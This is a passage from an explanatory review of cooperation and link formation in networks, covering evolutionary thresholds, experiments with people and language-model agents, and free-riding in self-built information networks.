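The threshold is 2.04 for a ring of 100 agents, 3 for a ring of eight, and infinite for a ring of four. In general, no benefit is large enough if each agent is linked to half the group or more, so a clique never supports cooperation under these conditions.

### Hubs, strong ties and irregular networks

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the exact threshold for any network under death–birth updating and weak selection. They trace behaviour backwards, from each agent to the neighbour it copied, then to whoever that neighbour had copied, and so on. These trails are random walks on the network, and two agents behave alike once their trails have met. Let *t*ₙ be the average time that two trails take to meet if they start at the two ends of a random walk of *n* steps. Selection favours cooperation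 if *t*₃ is larger than *t*₁ and

*b*/*c* > *t*₂/(*t*₃ − *t*₁).

A cooperator competes for imitators with agents two steps away. It bears the cost *c* while such a rival doesn't cooperate, for a time proportional to *t*₂. However, its neighbours cooperate more often than the rival's neighbours do, by an amount proportional to *t*₃ − *t*₁.

The table shows the thresholds for several networks. All but the one for the line of four come from Allen and colleagues, and those for stars assume many leaves. Agents in this model compare average payoffs per neighbour, not totals.

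| Network | *b*/*c* must exceed |
|---|---|
| Star | impossible |
| Clique | impossible |
| Four agents in a line | 4 |
| Two stars, linked through their centres | 2.5 |
| Two stars, linked through a leaf of each | 3 |
| Star whose leaves are also linked in pairs | 8 |
| Many stars, with all their centres linked to each other | 1.5 |

On a star, a walk alternates between the centre and the leaves, so it ends on the same side after one step as after three. So *t*₃ equals *t*₁, and cooperators gain no advantage from having similar neighbours. A single link between two stars removes this obstacle. In the free-riding model, linking two centres this way could lower welfare.

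Allen and colleagues also calculated thresholds for 1.3 million randomly generated networks of 100 to 150 agents. A large enough benefit would favour cooperation in 71 per cent of them, and in those networks the threshold was always above the average number of neighbours. The connected stars in the last row of the table are an exception, with a threshold of 1.5 and an average of two neighbours. Networks can have different thresholds even when their agents have the same numbers of links.

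Cooperation does best when each agent has one strong tie. In a large regular network where everyone has ten neighbours, *b*/*c* must exceed 10 for cooperation to spread if all ten count equally, but only 3.6 if one of them accounts for as many interactions as the other nine together. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, call this kind of number the effective degree. Cooperation may therefore spread more easily among people with many acquaintances and one close friend than a count of their contacts suggests.

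Researchers disagreed for some time about whether hubs help cooperation. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* describes simulations with strong selection, in which payoffs alone determine who is copied, and networks with very unequal degrees greatly increased cooperation. Under weak selection the effect is the opposite. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, compared three types of network with about four neighbours per agent, and the one with hubs needed the highest *b*/*c* for selection to favour cooperation. This threshold doesn't settle which network is better for cooperation because it gives only the point at which selection starts to help, as *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) points out.

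Xiong and colleagues also make an agent's fitness depend on its own payoff plus λ times the average payoff of its neighbours. Agents with prosperous neighbours therefore attract more imitators if λ is positive and fewer if it is negative. On a long ring, the threshold becomes (2 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is 1.67 when λ is 0.5 and 3 when λ is −0.5. In networks with hubs, a single agent with a λ far from zero can shift the threshold for everyone, and its influence grows roughly in proportion to its number of links.

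### A game in which copying neighbours does harm

Clusters help in the donation game because a cooperator does best among other cooperators. In other games, agents do best by differing from their neighbours. Hauert and Doebeli (2004) reported that spatial structure often inhibits cooperation in one of these, the snowdrift game. In this game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Clearing it is worth *b* to each and costs *c*, which they split if both shovel. A driver does better to shovel alone than to stay stuck, but does best when only the other shovels.

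Suppose *b* = 1.4 and *c* = 1. Two shovellers get 0.9 each. If only one agent shovels, it gets 0.4 and the other gets 1.4. If neither shovels, both get 0. In a large clique, shovellers and shirkers do equally well when 44 per cent of agents shovel, so both persist. On a ring, a shoveller next to a shirker gets at most 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, while the shirker gets at least 1.4. If each agent compares itself with a neighbour and copies that neighbour only if it does better, shovelling can never spread and eventually disappears. Copying makes neighbours alike, so shovellers end up beside other shovellers, where shovelling benefits them least.

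The word "often" matters because the same ring favours shovelling under death–birth updating. There, a border shirker who reconsiders compares a shoveller who earns 1.3 with a distant shirker who earns 0. The network's effect therefore depends on the game and on how agents copy, and experiments are needed to show whether people copy in either way.

### Experiments with people

In one series of experiments, people cooperated as the rule predicts. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, placed people on a ring with one, two or three neighbours on each side. In each round, a participant either did nothing or paid 10 points per neighbour to give every neighbour the same benefit. Participants then saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned.

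In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight. Each had two neighbours, and cooperation produced a benefit six times its cost. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when the software reshuffled positions before every round. The difference in the second half of the sessions would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

The second experiment had 1,163 online participants, who played 15 rounds in groups of about 24. It tested every combination of two, four or six neighbours and benefits of two, four or six times the cost. Cooperation settled at a stable level in the three combinations in which *b*/*c* was above *k*, and kept falling in the other six. Cooperators also became clustered only when *b*/*c* was above *k*, and defectors earned clearly more than cooperators only when it was not. When Rand and colleagues reshuffled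 positions in the three successful combinations, cooperation declined. The exact thresholds for 24 agents on a ring are higher than *k*, at 2.2 with two neighbours and 5.5 with four, but all three combinations exceed them.

Most other experiments found no benefit from fixed networks. The largest, *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012), had 1,229 Spanish school students play at the same time. It placed 625 on a lattice (a grid in which everyone has four neighbours) and 604 on a network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Two cooperators got 7 each, a defector got 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector got 0. Cooperation fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent over 51 rounds, with almost identical curves on both networks.

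Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, placed groups of 24 people on five networks, ranging from four separate cliques to a random network. In every network, each participant had five neighbours and could contribute up to 10 points per round to a pool shared with them. Over 23 games, average contributions declined similarly on all five networks, with no significant difference between networks in any round.

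Suri and Watts then replaced four players with programs. Programs that always contributed everything raised their neighbours' contributions, and programs that never contributed lowered them. Because people responded to both high and low contributions, clusters gave no overall advantage. When the programs that contributed everything sat next to each other, people with two of them as neighbours contributed less than people with one, perhaps because free-riding had become more tempting. These programs didn't raise the contributions of people two steps away, so cooperation spread only to direct neighbours.

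People cooperate more when they can choose whom to deal with. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) found that cooperation failed when participants could rarely change their links but stayed high when they could change them often. Participants tended to cut links to defectors and form new ones with cooperators.

### Why the results differ

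Rand and colleagues (2014) point out that the earlier experiments mostly didn't meet the condition *b*/*c* > *k*. Payoffs that don't separate into a benefit and a cost have an equivalent ratio, which is (7 + 10)/(10 − 7), or 5.67, in the game Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used.

| Experiment | *b*/*c* or equivalent | Neighbours | Saw neighbours' payoffs? | Did a fixed network sustain cooperation? |
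|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues (2014), three combinations | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4, always below the ratio | Yes | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues (2014), the other six | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6, never below the ratio | Yes | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, unequal degrees | 5.67 | 3.1 on average | Yes | No |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | No | No |
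| Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, fixed links | 2 | 3.25 on average | No | No |

The experiment of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues is the difficult case, because its payoffs met the condition. Rand and colleagues reply that it tested each network only once, giving just two independent observations, and that its participants, students aged 17 and 18, may have experimented more than older people. Experimenting breaks up clusters, since a player surrounded by cooperators may suddenly defect. In Rand and colleagues' own experiment, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time when *b*/*c* was above *k*, and 14.1 per cent of the time when it wasn't. At the 5.1 per cent rate, the theoretical threshold for *b*/*c* is 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four, and the ratios in their successful combinations still exceeded it.

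Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues make the more basic objection that people don't copy success. Their participants could see how much better a neighbour had done, but this did not predict what they chose next. Participants who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected hardly responded to their neighbours, or became less likely to cooperate when more of them did. The researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) models a population of people who behave this way, along with some who nearly always cooperate and some who nearly always defect, and finds the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a fully mixed population.

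The results of Rand and colleagues may therefore be right even if imitation doesn't explain them. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may cooperate as long as they don't end up worse off than if nobody had played. If *b* is above *ck*, one cooperating neighbour covers the cost of helping all *k* neighbours, so such people would follow the same rule. The threat of losing neighbours' future cooperation is a less likely explanation, because the cost of cooperating and the benefit at risk both grow in proportion to *k*. That threat should work equally well with two neighbours or six, yet the condition involving *k* still mattered when Rand and colleagues controlled for *b*/*c*.

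The positive evidence comes from one research team and from rings with at most six neighbours. It would be stronger if someone repeated the test many times on larger networks with unequal degrees, using payoffs that meet the exact threshold for each network.

### Experiments with AI agents

The first tests with language models gave little evidence that a fixed network helps them cooperate. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated the ring experiments of Rand and colleagues with groups of 8 and 25 copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were told to pretend to be human. With two neighbours and a benefit of six times the cost, GPT-4 cooperated more when the software reshuffled partners than when neighbours were fixed, the reverse of what people did. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever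 the benefit or number of neighbours. GPT-4 cooperated more on sparse rings with large benefits, but the paper describes it as responsive to these values in one place and barely sensitive to them in another. Both models are now several generations old.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated the Spanish school experiment with nine open-weight models, using the same networks and payoffs. They called the two choices green and brown to make the game harder to recognise. Cooperation on the lattice varied widely between models, so the researchers continued with Meta's Llama 4, which came closest to the human average. The table shows how often the average player cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets.

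| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Unequal degrees, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Lattice, neighbours reshuffled each round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Unequal degrees, neighbours reshuffled each round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The agents behaved like people on the lattice partly because the researchers chose the model for its behaviour there. They did not choose it for its behaviour on the network with unequal degrees, where it cooperated about as much as on the lattice. So hubs did not raise cooperation among these agents, just as they did not among the students. The effect of keeping neighbours fixed is less clear. Cooperation among people was about 8 points higher with fixed neighbours, but they played both versions in one session and may have changed their behaviour with experience.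 Among the AI agents, it was 5 points higher on the lattice and 5 points lower on the network with unequal degrees.

Individual agents behaved less like people than the averages suggest. They differed less from each other than people did, especially on the lattice, and usually reacted more sharply to how many neighbours had cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some of the results closer to the human ones, but the remaining agents still didn't make decisions the way people do. The researchers conclude that language models can't stand in for people just because their average results match. Experiments with people may also be a poor guide to how AI agents will behave, since changing the model can affect the level of cooperation more than changing the network does.

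Neither experiment tested directly whether language models copy neighbours who do well. In Ilami and Heydari's experiment, where clusters did worst, agents never saw what others earned. They therefore couldn't copy successful neighbours, and clusters couldn't protect cooperators in the way the theory of imitation describes.

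## When agents choose their own links

In nearly all the models so far, the network was fixed. Real agents often choose whom to deal with, as people did in the experiments where they could cut links to defectors. Once links are a choice, agents can also go wrong in building the network, because a link often benefits others who don't pay for it. (The worked figures below are original calculations from the models' formulas, except where a source is named.)

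### An efficient star without a centre

Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, analysed what they call the connections model. An agent gets δ from each neighbour, δ² from each agent two steps away, δ³ from each agent three steps away, and so on, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Each link costs *c* to both of its agents, so

payoff = sum of δ^(distance) over everyone the agent can reach − *c* × (number of its links).

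Two agents must both agree to form a link, but either can cut it alone. A network is pairwise stable if no agent would gain by cutting one of its own links, and no two unlinked agents could form a link that makes one of them better off and the other no worse off. Nash equilibrium is a poor fit here because it only considers changes by one agent at a time, and two agents who both want a link must both change their choices to create it.

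If *c* is below δ − δ², adding a direct link always raises welfare, so the clique has the highest welfare. If *c* is above δ + δ²(*n* − 2)/2, where *n* is the number of agents, having no links is best. In between, the star is best because it connects everyone with the fewest links and keeps all agents within two steps of each other.

Suppose there are five agents, with δ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.55.

| Network | Payoffs | Welfare | Pairwise stable? |
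|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 each | 0 | Yes |
| Ring | 0.40 each | 2.00 | Yes |
| Star | −0.20 for the centre, 0.70 for each leaf | 2.60 | No: the centre gains by cutting a link |

A leaf has no other neighbours, so linking to it gives the centre only 0.50 and costs 0.55. The centre therefore cuts its links, much as the overburdened centre did in the model of sharing. On the ring, each link also connects an agent to others further on, so cutting one would save 0.55 but lose 0.56. At these values, the ring and the empty network are the only stable networks of five agents. With stable networks in place of equilibria, the price of stability is 1.3 and the price of anarchy is infinite. Jackson and Wolinsky prove that whenever *c* is above δ, every linked agent in a stable network has at least two links, which rules out the star.

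The leaves could easily pay the centre the missing 0.05 each, but payments can also encourage links that lower total welfare. When three agents are linked in a line and have equal bargaining power, each end agent pays the middle one δ²/3. The two ends can avoid this payment by linking to each other. At δ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3 they do, and total welfare falls from 1.3 to 1.2.

Jackson and Wolinsky show that no rule for dividing the gains avoids such problems in every case if it treats agents alike and shares what a connected group produces among its members. Suppose that two linked agents produce 1, three in a line produce 1.1, and three in a clique produce 1. The middle agent of the line must get at least 0.5, or it would drop one neighbour and split 1 equally with the other. That leaves at most 0.3 for each end agent, and the two would each get 0.33 by linking to each other. Dividing all output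 equally among everybody, including agents who produce nothing, solves the problem because each agent then wants the total to be as large as possible.

Agents may also form too many links. In the paper's second model, researchers divide their time equally among joint projects. Four researchers get the highest total payoff by working in two pairs, where each gets 3. If two researchers from different pairs start a project together, they each get 3.25 and their old partners drop to 2. The only stable network links all four researchers to each other, and each gets 2.33.

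### When one side pays

In Bala and Goyal's 2000 model, an agent can create a link alone by paying its whole cost. In the five-agent example, a link costs 1.10 in total. If each leaf pays for its own link, it receives 1.25 and keeps 0.15, while the centre receives 2.00 and pays nothing. No agent gains by changing its links, so the star is an equilibrium. Welfare is still 2.60, and the price of stability falls to 1. Having no links is also an equilibrium, because the first link would cost 1.10 and bring its creator only 0.50.

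In another version of Bala and Goyal's model, information flows only to the agent who pays for the link, and it loses no value as it travels. The only strict equilibrium with any links is then a ring, in which each agent pays for one link and hears from everybody. In a strict equilibrium, any agent who changed its own links would be worse off. Larrosa and Tohmé (2026), in *Formation of Circular Directed Networks with Shared Link Costs*, also arrive at a ring, but each agent pays 1 for every link on the paths that bring it information, no matter who created the link. If five agents hold information worth 2, 2, 4, 3 and 3, each agent on the ring gets all 14, pays 4 for four links and keeps 10.

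No network can do better for anyone, so the ring is efficient. A star in which the centre contacts every leaf and every leaf contacts the centre also gives everyone 10. It fails to be a strict equilibrium only because a leaf could contact another leaf instead of the centre at no loss. The result also depends on information not being lost as agents pass it on. On a ring of 100, some information passes through 98 other agents before it arrives, and if one agent stops listening, the agents further along lose the information it used to pass on.

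*Self-organizing Networks of Information Gathering Cognitive Agents* (Alaa, Ahuja and van der Schaar, 2015) models agents, such as sensors or phones, whose information may overlap. One side bears the cost of each link, information passes through intermediaries, and additional information has diminishing value. If all links cost the same, the price of anarchy is 1, meaning every equilibrium is socially optimal, when the cost is low enough that everyone connects or high enough that nobody does. At costs in between, agents can fail to coordinate.

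Suppose three agents each hold a different unit of information, *h* units are worth ln(1 + *h*), and a link costs 0.5. If there are no links, creating one gains an agent only ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41, so nobody does, and welfare is 2.08. If two of the agents link to the third, each gains ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 from its link, and welfare is 3.16. Both networks are equilibria, so the price of anarchy is 1.52 and the price of stability is 1. More overlap between agents' information lowers the paper's upper limit on the loss in this range, because agents gain less from connecting. But if some agents cost more to contact than others, agents may pay for an expensive link when a cheaper one would have brought the same information. The price of anarchy can then be above 1 even when everyone connects.

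### How bad a self-built network can be

Computer scientists have studied the price of anarchy of link formation since 2003, when Fabrikant and colleagues introduced the network creation game. Each agent's cost is α for every link it buys plus the sum of its distances to all other agents. In a later variant, only the distance to the farthest agent counts. *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game* (Schlegel, 2026) summarises known results showing that, in both versions, the price of anarchy grows more slowly than any power of the number of agents, *n*. In the original version, it stays below a fixed number if α is well below *n* or above about 2*n*, but nobody knows whether this holds when α is close to *n*.

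For the variant, Schlegel shows that the loss has no fixed limit when the link price α is 1. OpenAI's GPT Astra model found the proof, which constructs ever larger equilibrium networks with long distances. The smallest has 59,280 agents, each 8 steps from the agent farthest away, compared with 2 steps or fewer on a star. Buying new links would bring an agent's farthest contact at most one step closer, which saves no more than the links cost. The network's total cost is 3.3 times that of a star. The next network in the series has about 120 million agents and costs 6.0 times as much as a star, so the loss grows without limit but extremely slowly. The result also depends on agents being indifferent to buying links at a price of 1, because they would start buying if the price were slightly lower.

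Other versions have larger losses. In *Network Creation Games with 2-Neighborhood Maximization* (2025), agents care only about how many others are within two steps. In some equilibria everyone is within two steps, but agents buy so many links that the network costs more than a star by a factor that grows with the logarithm of *n*/α. *Cooperation in Bilateral Generalized Network Creation* (2025) requires both sides to agree to a link, and finds a price of anarchy that can grow with the square root of α.

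### The law of the few

So far in this section, agents have chosen only their links. In *The Law of the Few*, Galeotti and Goyal (2010) also let them decide how much information to gather. The paper tries to explain why most people get their information from a small minority who seem much like everyone else. In one study the paper cites, 20 per cent of 4,000 people were the main source of information for the rest.

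An agent's payoff is

*f*(own information + neighbours' information) − *c* × own information − *k* × links it pays for

where *c* is now the cost of gathering a unit of information and *k* the cost of a link. One side pays for a link, but both can use it. Apart from the cost of links, this is the free-riding model, so an agent that gathers anything tops up its total to a fixed level *e*\*. If *k* is above *c* × *e*\*, gathering is cheaper than linking, and everyone works alone. If *k* is below that, a strict equilibrium follows from these steps:

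1. If linking to an agent is worth the cost for one agent, it is worth it for all the others.
2. Everyone who gathers is therefore linked to everyone else who gathers, so together they gather exactly *e*\*, however large the group is.
3. A link is worth paying for only if the agent at the other end gathers more than *k*/*c*. Since the total is *e*\*, the number of gatherers can't exceed *ce*\*/*k* + 1.
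4. Everyone else gathers nothing and links to all the gatherers.

As the group grows, the share of agents who gather information falls towards zero. Even identical agents end up in very different roles, and if gathering is slightly easier for one agent, that agent becomes the only hub.

Galeotti and Goyal's example uses the same values as the free-riding section, with *f* = ln(1 + total), *c* = 1/2 and *e*\* = 1. If a link costs 0.3, the strict equilibrium is a star whose centre gathers 1 unit and whose leaves pay for the links. This is also the equilibrium with the highest welfare, so the last column of the table shows the price of stability.

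| Agents | Gathered in equilibrium | Gathered at the optimum | Equilibrium welfare | Optimal welfare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 1.37 | 3.92 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 1 | 19 | 3.73 | 17.76 | 4.76 |
| 100 | 1 | 199 | 39.11 | 400.63 | 10.24 |

The optimum is also a star in which only the hub gathers, so the agents build the right network but the hub gathers far too little. Agents can also fail to form links that would be worthwhile. If a link costs more than 0.5, nobody links, because an agent can gather a unit itself for 0.5. Yet with four agents the star remains optimal until a link costs 1.35, since a hub that gathered 7 units would be worth the cost of linking to.

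A strict equilibrium can still be fragile. As in the free-riding model, a small mistake by the hub can end with the leaves gathering the information, because what they gather reaches the hub through the links they pay for. If information flowed only to the agent who pays for a link, the hub would get none from the leaves and would return to gathering 1 unit.

### When the law of the few fails

The law depends on hubs accepting every link. If both agents must agree to a link and split its cost, a hub has no reason to accept a neighbour that gathers nothing. Galeotti and Goyal show that everyone then gathers at least *k*/(2*c*), which is 0.3 units in the example. One equilibrium for four agents is a ring on which each gathers a third of a unit. Everyone ends up with one unit, as on the star, but welfare is 0.91 instead of 1.37 because the ring has four links rather than three and total gathering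 is a third higher. If leaves can pay the hub for access, the star becomes an equilibrium again, but the hub still gathers too little because the payment doesn't depend on how much it gathers.

The law can also fail when information passes through intermediaries. Galeotti and Goyal find equilibria in which the hub gathers no information and only connects agents who do. Alaa and colleagues show that the outcome then depends on how much agents' information overlaps. If links are easy to form and the overlap is complete, exactly one agent gathers information. If there is no overlap, there are equilibria in which every agent gathers a little, however large the group, although the total is the same.

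Agents can also differ in their budgets. In *Free Riding in Networks* (Kinateder and Merlino, 2021), each agent divides a budget between gathering, links and private consumption. If links are expensive enough, poorer agents can contribute more than richer ones. In large groups, free-riding reduces inequality when budgets are similar, because all agents can afford the same links, but increases it when budgets are very unequal, because richer agents can afford access to more contributors. In *Public Goods in Endogenous Networks*, Kinateder and Merlino (2017) find that chosen networks reduce inequality when agents differ in how cheaply they can produce the good, but increase it when they differ in how much they value it.

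The best way for a planner to redistribute income depends on whether agents can choose their links. On a fixed network with a core of contributors, the planner should give more to the core. If agents can change their links, the planner should instead give more to agents who value the good highly but lack the resources to become central, according to the 2021 paper.

*Homophily and Specialization in Networks* (Allmis and Merlino, 2023) adds a second kind of information, and people differ in how much they care about each. When links are expensive, people link only to the two with the most extreme tastes. As links get cheaper, more people link to these two, which raises welfare but also polarisation, meaning how much people's information differs. If links are cheaper still, people with moderate tastes may link to a moderate contributor, which can raise welfare further. But with even cheaper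 links, that contributor may stop gathering information and link to an extreme one, leaving the other moderates with information that suits them less. Cheaper links can therefore lower welfare even in the best equilibrium. A planner with a small budget should subsidise the existing large contributors, while one with a large budget should subsidise a single person with average tastes, who may become the hub for everybody.

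In *Acquiring Information through Peers*, Herskovic and Ramos (2020) find that identical agents also form a core and a periphery, with unequal payoffs, when they want to act like others as well as be right.

### Experiments with people and AI agents

Chen, Lane and McDonald (2025), in *Endogenous network formation in local public goods*, tested the theory on people who differed in their production costs and in how much they valued the good. As predicted, they formed networks with a core and a periphery. But they often produced more and created more links than predicted, which sometimes reduced efficiency. With repetition, their behaviour moved somewhat closer to the equilibrium. In theory the core produces too little, so extra production should help, and any loss presumably came from redundant links or duplicated work.

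In *Information Acquisition and Exchange in Social Networks*, Goyal, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2015) varied the costs of information and links. When links became relatively cheaper, participants gathered less information in total but linked more, so each had access to about as much as before, and welfare rose. This matches the theory, in which cheaper links save costs without adding information. *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games* (2024) studies settings where agents' efforts reinforce each other, and finds that groups who choose their own links also miss some of the possible gains.

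*ToMPO* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025 on similar tasks, with three simulations per setting. In one game, agents chose mutual links and then efforts that reinforced their neighbours' efforts. Each link had a cost, and effort was capped. All nine models achieved between 0.1 and 3.3 per cent of the best possible total payoff. DeepSeek-V3's agents chose almost exactly the individually best efforts for the network they had formed, yet reached only 1 per cent. Either they formed a poor network, or individually best efforts left most of the possible gain unused, as the theory of reinforcing efforts predicts. The published scores don't separate these two explanations.

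In another game, agents chose groups and then contributed to a shared pot, which the software multiplied and divided equally within the group. OpenAI's o3 reached 88 per cent of the best possible total and GPT-4o reached 45 per cent. With the paper's example multiplier of 1.5, an agent that contributes everything gets 0.5 whether it is alone or in a fully cooperative group. Forming groups therefore could not raise the best possible total and only let agents free-ride. The agents could have reached that total by staying alone and contributing everything.

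### Fixed and chosen links compared

When agents can choose their links, they avoid much of the duplicated work that fixed networks cause. In the free-riding section, linking the centres of two stars lowered welfare because the leaves of one centre lost their provider. If a link costs 0.3 and agents can choose, those leaves switch to the centre that still gathers. The two stars become a single star of eight, the group gathers one unit instead of two, and welfare rises from 2.75 to 2.95.

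However, the shortfall in gathering gets worse when agents choose their own links. The table compares 100 such agents with 100 agents on a fixed ring, where every second agent gathers one unit in the stable equilibrium. Each link costs 0.3 in both cases.

| 100 agents | Units gathered in equilibrium | Equilibrium welfare | Optimal welfare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring | 50 | 34.6 | 65.8 | 1.90 |
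| Links chosen by the agents | 1 | 39.1 | 400.6 | 10.24 |

The agents who choose their links are better off, but they achieve a far smaller share of what their group could. When a hub reaches everyone, each unit of information it gathers is worth 100 times as much to the group as to the hub, but the hub gathers only enough for its own needs.
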